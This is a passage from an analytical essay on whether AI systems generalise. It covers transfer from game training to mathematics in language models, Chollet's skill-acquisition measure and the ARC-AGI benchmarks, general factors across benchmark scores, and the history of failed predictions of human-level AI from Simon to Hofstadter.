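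*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports modest improvements on other kinds of mathematics and more limited ones outside it. On zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out facts such as which neighbour owns the zebra, the largest models got worse as training continued. This may not contradict the gains on puzzles in the other study, because a number puzzle may share much more with mathematics than a puzzle about neighbours does. Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected the results to depend on such details.

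### From simple games to mathematics

Training in the opposite direction is more surprising. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three games that contained no mathematics problems: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. Training then made it more likely to write what the winning side had written and less likely to write what the losing side had.

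The researchers tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems and two sets of questions on science and other subjects. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been pretrained, improved from an average of 34.0 per cent to 44.5. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4. As a comparison, the researchers trained the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. This raised the average to 39.7, so more than half of the gain was available without any self-play.

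Liu and colleagues looked for reasoning habits that might have carried over from games to mathematics. They used a second language model to classify the reasoning in 290 games and more than 46,000 answers to mathematics problems. Late in training, case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the answers, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the answers. Case-by-case reasoning could plausibly explain transfer, because a poker player who considers calling and folding separately is using a method that also helps with equations.

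But the games may have taught the model to use abilities it already had. A model with only pretraining may ramble or fail to give its answer in the required form. The games rewarded the model for reasoning step by step and finishing with a clearly marked answer, which the mathematics tests also required. The gains for other models fit this explanation. A larger Qwen model with only pretraining also improved by about 10 points, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, improved by only 2.0. Its starting average was 23.9 per cent, so it had plenty of room to improve further.

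Practice in giving answers can't explain everything, though. All of the models had the same opportunity to learn the format, but those that trained against random opponents collapsed, and those that trained against a fixed opponent improved less than those that played themselves. The quality of the opposition seems to have mattered, at least for these models.

### A weaker result the second time

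In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL with its official code to compare it with their own method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-4B-Base before and after training on the three games.

| Test | Liu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.4 → 78.2 | 65.8 → 71.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.6 → 19.7 | 10.0 → 10.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.2 → 13.3 | 3.3 → 6.7 |
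| OlympiadBench | 33.3 → 41.8 | 33.3 → 34.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 42.4 → 61.6 | 50.0 → 45.0 |
| Minerva Math | 29.4 → 42.6 | 24.3 → 42.3 |
| GPQA | 30.6 → 40.1 | 30.6 → 36.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 → 58.5 | 47.2 → 53.9 |
| Average | 34.0 → 44.5 | 33.1 → 37.5 |

The average gain fell from 10.5 points to 4.4, and half of the remaining gain came from Minerva Math. This partial failure to replicate is not decisive. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a score of 10 per cent means three correct answers, and the fall on AMC 2023 was two problems out of 40. Feng and colleagues were also promoting a rival method and had no particular reason to get the best results from SPIRAL.

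Their method tries to reward reasoning that would be useful outside the game. GPT-4 rates each game's reasoning for how abstract it is (φ, from 0 to 1) and for whether it develops from turn to turn (ψ, from −1 to 1). Training then uses

adjusted reward = game reward × φ + 0.2 × ψ

Suppose a player wins a game worth 1 point. If she enumerated the possibilities and built on her earlier conclusions, φ and ψ might both be 1, giving a reward of 1.2. If she won by remembering that kings usually win, and her reasoning stayed the same throughout, φ and ψ might both be 0, and she would get nothing for the win.

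Models trained this way did better than SPIRAL on seven of the eight tests in the table, with 76 per cent on MATH500 and 20 per cent on AIME 2024, though the AIME score is again only six problems out of 30. The method also weakens the claim that games alone teach general reasoning, because GPT-4 can already recognise good mathematical reasoning and in effect selects which parts of the model's play to keep. GPT-4's role resembles that of the hint that helped Gick and Holyoak's students, or of a chess teacher pointing out the mathematics on the board.

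*Play to Generalize* (2025) describes a model that takes in text and images and was trained on the game Snake and a task about rotated objects. It improved on Atari games it had not trained on and on tests that combine pictures with reasoning, including mathematics. Training on both tasks helped more than training on either one alone. This suggests that some skill at interpreting images carries over to other tasks, but it doesn't show whether skill at making images would.

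### Games against mathematics and code

In the most convincing human training trials, the control group learned something else. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used a similar design with copies of the small model Qwen3.5-4B. They trained one copy on 100 games, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 coding problems, using much the same procedure. They then tested all three copies and the original on the same 3,100 reasoning problems from Reasoning Gym, which were of 31 types, including algebra, geometry and networks of connected points.

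The original model answered 56.0 per cent of the questions correctly. The copy trained on code reached 59.0 per cent, the one trained on mathematics 62.3, and the one trained on games 63.5. Training on games appears to have improved reasoning slightly more than training on mathematics did.

The order depends on how much the models were allowed to write. Games came first with a limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer, but mathematics came first with limits of 2,000 or 8,000, and the difference at 16,000 was too small to be sure of. The researchers also trained each copy only once, so another run might have put mathematics ahead.

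Much of the improvement may have come from finishing more answers within the 32,000-token limit. The original model reached the limit on 22.6 per cent of its answers, while the copy trained on games did so on only 6.5 per cent. If none of the unfinished answers were right, the share of finished answers that were right fell from 72 per cent to 68 per cent. This doesn't mean the model got worse at reasoning, because the trained copy was finishing problems that the original had not, and these were probably harder. Reaching an answer sooner is still a useful skill, and a person might also transfer it from games to exams.

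On tests further from the games, the benefit disappeared. The model's score on competition mathematics went from 78.6 to 78.4 per cent, with a margin of error of about two points. On two tests of repairing real software, one score fell from 9.6 to 7.2 per cent and the other rose from 8.0 to 8.9 per cent, but either change could have been due to chance.

This result is hard to reconcile with SPIRAL's if games teach mathematical reasoning as such. The two results are easier to reconcile if games mainly help models with little training use abilities they already have, since Qwen3.5-4B was already much better at competition problems than the models Liu and colleagues trained. The two studies also used different games, and three simple games that require calculation might teach more mathematics than a hundred that mostly involve moving around a grid.

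### Transfer or overlap

A language model can appear to transfer a skill when the test material was already in its pretraining text, which may include old competition problems with their solutions and discussions of most well-known games. Comparing a model before and after training on games removes part of this problem, because both versions had the same pretraining. But the training could still make the model better at retrieving solutions from that pretraining, which would raise its score even if its reasoning had not improved.

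Newer tests help because problems written after a model's training data was collected can't be in that data, but the protection is only partial because new problems can closely resemble old ones. After training on games, Qwen3.5-4B scored exactly the same as before on AIME 2026 and on a university-run competition from February 2026.

*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) explains why theory doesn't settle the matter either. The main mathematical results about generalization assume that new data resemble the training data, and when they don't, there are no guarantees in the general case. It is also hard to say which tasks count as different for a model trained on a large part of what people have written.

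The board-game networks avoid this problem. They began with random weights and were not trained on any text, so a network trained on Gomoku could have brought only its Gomoku training to Connect6. This is real transfer, so the unqualified claim that "software lacks transfer" has been false since at least 2021. But it was near transfer between games with similar goals, and it depended on people matching up the boards and moves in advance.

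Failures to transfer need to be interpreted as carefully as successes, because the same model can score very differently on the same game depending on how the game is presented. In Creus Castanyer and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 11.4 per cent of the maximum Craftax score when it saw the game as a grid of symbols, 3.7 per cent when it saw pictures, and 0.3 per cent when it read the game's original text descriptions. Someone who had tested only the text version might have concluded that the model could transfer almost no skill to the game.

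Nobody has shown reliable far transfer in software. Game training produces clear gains on puzzles, uncertain gains on mathematics and none so far on repairing software. But chess, music and memory training don't produce reliable far transfer in people either. A lack of far transfer in machines therefore can't explain why people can do more kinds of things, unless people have a form of it that the human trials missed.

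A stricter test would combine the breadth of language models with the clean start of the board-game networks. Researchers could pretrain two models on ordinary text, removing every mention of Go for both and every mention of chess for only one. They would then teach both models Go and count the games each needed to reach a fixed standard. If the model that had read about chess needed fewer, the difference would be due to chess, provided the researchers had replaced the missing chess text with an equal amount of other text.

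## Tests of learning ability in current AI systems

Transfer experiments compare a system's performance on one task before and after training on another. Researchers can also give people and machines tasks that neither has practised, and record how much experience each needs to learn them. The AI researcher François Chollet developed the best-known tests of this kind. On the newest, the best score by a leading AI model rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September, or 99.9 per cent when the model could use its maker's system for managing its memory.

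### Skill and the efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of its intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and can probably learn other things. Deep Blue's skill at chess came from its engineers, so it is evidence only of their ability to learn.

Developers can also increase a system's skill at a task by giving it more data. Chollet describes a program that stores situations from a video game, each with the right action, and handles a new situation by copying the action for the most similar stored one. With enough examples it could play that game very well, but those examples would not help it play a different game.

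He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on new tasks for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

score = (skill × generalization difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

The full measure averages this over many tasks and gives more weight to the ones people value. Prior knowledge and experience are each measured by how much relevant information they contain, as a fraction of the information in a good solution. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a solution has to go beyond what worked in training. It is 0 if the simplest program that performed perfectly in training also passes the test.

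Chollet gives a small example of a task with higher generalization difficulty. In the training data, −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A longer program that stored both training numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would have answered correctly.

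Suppose, in an invented example, that three systems learn the same new game and become equally good at it.

| System | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Well-prepared learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The quick learner scores twice as high as the slow one because it needed less practice. The well-prepared learner needed as little practice as the quick one, but it scores lower because it started with more of the answer. Strictly, its score should be even lower, because Chollet calculates generalization difficulty relative to what a system starts with.

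Nobody can apply Chollet's formula exactly, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that program. Applying it also requires deciding what counts as prior knowledge. Chollet counts inborn knowledge of objects and numbers, but treats inborn strategies for learning as part of intelligence. He admits that this boundary is subjective. The same difficulty arises with people learning video games.

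The measure is closest to the common-learner reading because it concerns how quickly a system learns, but a system with a good set of tools could also score highly. Chollet thinks the mind is neither a blank slate nor just a collection of special-purpose programs, and he describes general intelligence as a matter of degree.

### Puzzles made of coloured grids

Chollet published a test along with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver sees a new first grid and has to choose the size of the second grid and fill it in. In one puzzle, a diagonal line grows across the grid and bounces off a red obstacle. In another, the solver has to work out which shape appears most often. Solvers get three attempts, and an answer counts only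 if the whole grid is correct.

The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things. They rely only on knowledge that Chollet considers close to innate, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small numbers can be added. This is meant to make the comparison between people and software fairer than it was on Atari games. The comparison still isn't completely fair, because adults have spent years looking at diagrams and patterns, and Chollet concedes that nobody knows exactly which knowledge is innate.

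He expected that a program with human-level scores could learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations. But he called this highly speculative and compared it to the psychologist Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in computer chess would lead to broader abilities.

Early progress was slow. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests. Language models grew much larger over the next few years, but those that answered without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

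Scores rose when systems began to adapt to each puzzle. In the 2024 contest, programs that continued training during the test reached 53.5 per cent. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, also did much better than earlier models. This is fairly good evidence that earlier models lacked something besides knowledge, since training on more text had not solved the problem. But within a few years engineers had supplied at least part of what was missing, in more than one way.

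The foundation released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The puzzles have rules with several steps, each depending on the one before, and take a person about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for the earlier set. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives the winning score in the 2025 contest as 24 per cent and the runner-up's as 16.5 per cent. The winners had trained a small model on artificially generated puzzles.

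### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until she acts. Nobody tells her what the keys do or what the goal is, so she has to try things, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognizable objects, so a player can't guess the goal from seeing a key and a door, the way people did in Dubey and colleagues' game.

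The foundation scores a program on each level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the program needed, then squaring the result. If the person needed 10 actions, a program that needs 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 50 scores 4 per cent. The foundation stops programs at about five times the person's number of actions.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a program that matched people on the first level and then got stuck would score 1/15, or 6.7 per cent. If it got stuck after matching them on the first four levels, it would score 10/15, or 66.7 per cent.

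When the foundation released the games in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50 per cent in the figures the foundation published in April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for two later models. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, only slightly more than a model would get by mastering the first level of every five-level game. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the same standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

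The 100 per cent score usually quoted for people on the ARC-AGI-3 games means that each game was solved by some people, not that any one person solved them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. OpenAI has an interest in making people look less capable, but one would expect an average well below 100 per cent when some testers fail to finish.

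The games overstate the difference between people and software in another way. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the foundation designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Its designers dropped games that people couldn't solve, so the early scores show how large a gap the designers could find rather than the gap on a typical unfamiliar task.

### Memory and the harness

How well a model plays depends partly on its harness, the software around it. ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps any notes the model writes but discards the private reasoning behind each move. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning and condenses long conversations so they fit in the model's working memory. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses, at six settings for how much it reasoned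 before each move.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the increase is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large.

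The same problem had held back GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it. Without those features, the model had to work out the game again before every move.

A person who forgot her reasoning after each move would also play badly, but that wouldn't prove she couldn't learn. The human testers kept their memories, so the Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people. But knowing what to write down is also a useful ability, and a person who knew she would remember only her notes would take very careful ones. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

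Other harnesses add more than memory. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. Some of the ability in the successful case presumably came from the researchers, whose methods suited one game and not the other. Astra's nearly perfect average with the Provider Adapter is harder to explain this way, because general memory features contain no advice about particular games.

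Most of Astra's ability therefore seems to be in the model, but it needs a good memory to use that ability fully. Earlier models' apparent inability to learn was probably partly a lack of memory. This fits the many-tools view, on which software has several separate shortfalls. Memory can't have been the only shortfall, since GPT-5.6 Sol had similar features and still scored only 38.3 per cent on easier games.

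Astra also played with a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for finding paths, then one for combat, then one for predicting where patrols would go. This resembles both Chollet's account of intelligence, in which a general system produces a narrow program for each task, and the common-learner reading, in which one learner has many separate skills. But programs that find paths through mazes are very common, so Astra may have been adapting tools it already had.

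### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

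This is a stronger result than a high score at chess, because Astra had to discover the rules as it played. But counting actions measures only the experience a player gains within a game. Chollet's formula also divides by prior knowledge, and Astra had far more of it than any person because it was pretrained on a huge amount of text. Astra might be like the well-prepared learner in the invented table. Nobody knows how much of its prior knowledge was relevant to these games, so its score on Chollet's full measure could be higher or lower than a person's.

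The action count also leaves out thinking, which was expensive. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

ARC Prize defines general AI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress, but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." Unlike driving, the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, all of which make learning easier.

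### Training for the test

A model could also do well on such tests because its developers had trained it on many similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen without anyone seeing the secret test. Developers could ask a model to invent and solve puzzles like the public ones, then check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of that type would be unfamiliar to the model.

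The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3. ARC puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning matched the numbers to the right colours even though the prompt didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much that material had raised its score.

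ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. The foundation published only 25 games and designed the 110 private ones to use many different mechanisms. Still, developers could train a model on thousands of other games that come without instructions. Without access to Astra's training data, outsiders can't easily know whether OpenAI did this.

The result would still be informative after such training, since many of the human testers had presumably played video games before, and a model that learned new games quickly after practising old ones would have transferred something. But the transfer would be fairly near, so Astra's score would be weak evidence about how quickly it could learn something other than a game on a grid.

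Chollet suggested a stricter procedure in 2019. Developers would train a system on one game, and an independent judge would measure how much experience it needed to learn secret variants of that game. The judge's independence would matter. ARC Prize has announced that five AI companies sponsor its work on ARC-AGI-3, although it has an outside academic panel to audit its scoring.

### One factor across many benchmarks

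AI models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, usually do well on others, just as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the differences in their scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examined 19 models on five benchmarks and put the figure at 90 per cent.

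This result could come from a general ability in software, but differences in scale could also produce it. A company that can afford a larger network can usually also afford more training text on every subject. Even if a model's skills at translation, arithmetic and programming were entirely separate, so that improving one did nothing for the others, a larger model with more training data would still tend to be better at all three.

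Scale could produce a factor of this size without any shared faculty. Suppose scale accounts for 75 per cent of the variation in scores on each of ten benchmarks, and the other 25 per cent comes from causes that affect only that benchmark. Scores on any two benchmarks will then correlate at 0.75, and one factor will account for 75 per cent of all the variation, the same figure as for the 156 models.

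There is some evidence that increasing a model's size improves many skills together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports three related factors, instead of one, across 29 models. The largest, which the researchers called comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Size could therefore account for about half of the variation in that factor. Better data and training methods might explain much of the rest, since they also tend to have this broad effect.

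Models are also less independent than people in a psychological study. Many come from the same company, and most learn from overlapping collections of text. If one collection explains both chemistry and law well, models trained on it may do well in both subjects without using the same ability. Differences in training don't as easily explain the human general factor, since no adult has a thousand times as much experience as another.

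None of this rules out a common learner in software. Pretraining is a single learning method that produces many skills, and a larger network may be better at learning all of them. To test whether the factor reflects more than scale, researchers would have to compare models of similar size and training data. If the factor almost disappeared, scale and data would probably explain it.

The number of factors also depends on the method. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70 per cent of the variation, but that two more were larger than chance would produce. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) favours a single factor, though it found links between particular tests that the factor didn't explain. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) divides performance into several stable skills, such as understanding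 long documents.

Creativity might have a general factor of its own. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative fields and found a factor that explained 81.5 per cent of the variation between them. It still explained 76.8 per cent after the researchers removed the part that reasoning ability could predict. But scale could explain this factor too, if larger models are more creative for reasons other than better reasoning.

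### Uneven ability

Even when test scores share a strong common factor, a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that seems easier. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, yet the model scored 7.8 per cent on games that members of the public could finish in minutes. Its poor memory explains part of this difference. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge, although some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models.

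*ARC-AGI-3* gives a more general explanation, which is that reasoning models do well where they have plenty of knowledge and where a program can check their answers during training, as in mathematics and programming. The foundation contrasts this with human reasoning, which it says is not limited by knowledge of a field. That seems to overestimate people. Chess masters remember random positions much worse than positions from real games, and players of Dubey and colleagues' game did much worse when they couldn't use their knowledge of objects. People are probably less uneven than current models, but they too reason much better about familiar things.

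Uneven ability makes it hard to use an intelligence test to choose a model. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' scores on the first two ARC tests with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. The models with higher ARC scores were not necessarily the ones people preferred, and high scorers did not reliably do well at answering questions, picking out names and facts from text, or programming.

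This result can be consistent with the studies that found one large factor. When models differ greatly in size, almost any two tests will rank them similarly, but among a few strong models of similar size, much smaller differences in training and style can determine the order. People casting preference votes also favor a pleasant manner, which has little to do with learning.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure how well a model performs across a broad range of tasks, without assuming that a hidden trait called intelligence explains the results. They imagine engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer optimizes a robot's performance across all three sports, while another looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The example shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing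 in a single underlying ability. But Dhar and colleagues assume that the sports have too little in common for such an ability to exist, which supporters of the generalization faculty hypothesis would dispute.

Dhar and colleagues' advice is sensible for choosing a model to do a known set of jobs, but less helpful for predicting how a model will handle a job that nobody thought to include in the test. A measure of learning speed could help with that prediction only if models that learn unfamiliar games quickly also learn unfamiliar work quickly. Chollet noted in 2019 that nobody had yet established such a connection for ARC, and Dhar and colleagues' comparisons give some reason to doubt it for ARC's first two versions.

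## Whether missing generality explains failed predictions of general AI

Researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and all the early dates passed without it. According to the generalization faculty hypothesis, the forecasters made one mistake. They saw a program do something that takes general ability in people and assumed that the program was close to having that ability. Some people did reason this way, but the most famous failed forecast was about chess, and a better understanding of what chess programs lacked would not have corrected it.

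### Predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years in a speech at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving*, and Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
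|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A computer proved a new theorem in 1996 |
| A computer will write music that critics consider valuable | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | Has not happened |

According to the AI researcher McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the theorem came from a computer at Argonne National Laboratory. It is debatable whether the theorem was important enough to count. The psychology prediction was about psychologists, who could have kept writing theories in words even if computers had become as intelligent as people, so missing generality can't explain why that prediction failed.

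Simon also expected machines to handle the whole range of problems that people handle in a "visible future". In 1965 he was more specific, writing that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do (quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). According to Dreyfus (1972) in *What Computers Can't Do*, Marvin Minsky of MIT thought that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted several computer scientists who expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to fifteen years.

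### The General Problem Solver

Simon and Allen Newell's confidence came partly from the Logic Theorist, a program that in 1957 proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous book on the foundations of mathematics. It used heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but sometimes fail, such as replacing a long expression with a shorter one. Simon and Newell thought people solve all kinds of problems with rules like these. With their colleague J. C. Shaw, they wrote a second program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), whose rules were not specific to logic.

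GPS worked roughly as follows.

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and find the differences.
2. Choose a difference to remove, preferably a hard one.
3. Look for an action that reduces differences of that kind.
4. If the action isn't possible yet, make it possible by treating that as a new goal and starting again.

The designers gave the example of a father taking his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, and a car reduces distance. His car won't start, so he needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the staff don't know he needs one, so he telephones them.

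This method solved puzzles such as getting three missionaries and three cannibals safely across a river. On harder problems, the number of possible actions grew too quickly. Minsky had warned in 1961 that trial and error becomes impractical when each attempt takes a lot of resources, because the program needs a good reason for each one. In 1967 Newell and a colleague retired GPS. The program and its data filled most of the computer's memory, and they thought conceptual difficulties would remain even on a larger machine.

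GPS is an awkward case for the hypothesis because its designers were trying to build generality. They succeeded to some extent, since the same method worked on logic and river-crossing problems, but it wasn't powerful enough to solve hard problems in either. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) describes Newell as increasingly occupied with the inflexibility that kept these early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. Simon and Newell seem to have underestimated how hard generality would be to build.

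A more specialized program by Hao Wang also beat theirs at logic. Dreyfus reports that it proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without heuristics. From this result, someone in the early 1960s might have guessed that a specialized program would eventually win at chess too.

### From chess to general ability

The mistaken inference has three steps:

1. People who play chess very well have general ability.
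2. Playing chess very well therefore takes general ability.
3. A machine that plays chess very well will therefore have general ability.

The second step does not follow from the first. Chess masters can hold a conversation and learn to drive, but so can nearly everyone who has never played chess. Even among people, general ability accounts for only about 5 per cent of the differences in how well they play, so chess skill is weak evidence of unusual general ability. The inference is tempting because, before there were chess programs, everyone who played chess well was human.

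One objection to this inference comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warns against confusing performance with competence. When a person does one thing well, we can usually guess what else she can do, but the same guess about a machine may be completely wrong. For example, McDermott pointed out in 1997 that Deep Blue could win a game of chess but couldn't recognize a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won.

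Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that it is a logical mistake to infer that a machine is generally intelligent because it passes a test that a generally intelligent machine would pass. The machine may have used a method that works only on that test. This is correct, but passing can still be evidence. If nobody can think of a narrow method that would pass the test, passing is a fairly good sign of a general method. This reasoning misled people in 1957 because they were bad at imagining narrow methods.

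Melanie Mitchell, who wrote *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, told Discover Magazine that people often commit the first-step fallacy when they describe advances on a single task. Dreyfus compared the fallacy to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. He was still writing about it forty years after his first book, in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012).

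Brooks, Roitblat and Mitchell could all be right even if human adaptability came from many tools, since a machine with one tool would still lack the others. Erik Larson's view that machines can't guess at explanations comes closer to naming a single missing faculty. Dreyfus also thought that people, unlike computers, could see at once what is relevant in a situation, and he connected this ability with having a body.

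### Hofstadter's guess

Few people stated the second step of the inference as openly as Douglas Hofstadter did in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He guessed that only "programs of general intelligence" would ever be able to beat everyone at chess, and that such a program might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes the passage and observes that Deep Blue thoroughly disproved it. Deep Blue couldn't even answer whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

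Writing after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their first match, in 1996, Davis thought Hofstadter had still been right about something deeper. Kasparov could step back from the game, work out where the machine was weak and exploit it, which Deep Blue could not do. A year later an improved Deep Blue won anyway, so any advantage Kasparov's general ability may have given him was not enough. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan thought Kasparov had prepared badly and played the second match without understanding the machine's weaknesses (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997, in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*).

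Hofstadter had changed his mind by then. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a report on the 1996 match, quotes him as saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said a program plays chess without deep thought in the way one can fly without flapping one's wings.

Hofstadter's 1979 guess is important because it was not an optimistic forecast. Someone who believes that champion chess takes general intelligence may expect general AI too soon if she sees chess programs improving quickly, or expect a champion chess program too late if she is sure that general AI is far away. The hypothesis predicts only the first error, and Hofstadter's was closer to the second.

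### Three conditions for blaming the mistake

Overlooking generality explains a failed forecast only if the forecaster thought the task required general ability, the program that eventually did it lacked that ability, and the forecaster would have predicted a later date if they had known this in advance.

| Forecast | Did the forecaster think the task took general ability? | Did the successful program lack it? | Would a correct view have given a later date? |
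|---|---|---|---|
| Simon on chess, 1957 | Partly | Yes | No, probably an earlier one |
| Hofstadter on chess, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No, an earlier one |
| Simon and Minsky on human-level AI, 1960s | Yes, by definition | No such program existed | Possibly |
| Early researchers on translation | Apparently not | Not clearly | Yes |

Simon thought that playing chess took selective search guided by rules of thumb, and that the same processes were central to human problem-solving. To that extent, he assumed that chess took a general ability, which Deep Blue didn't have. But if he had known in 1957 that a narrow machine could become champion, he would have had more reason to expect a computer champion soon, because a narrow machine ought to be easier to build than a general one. His forecast was already thirty years too early, so a correct view of generality would have made it even less accurate.

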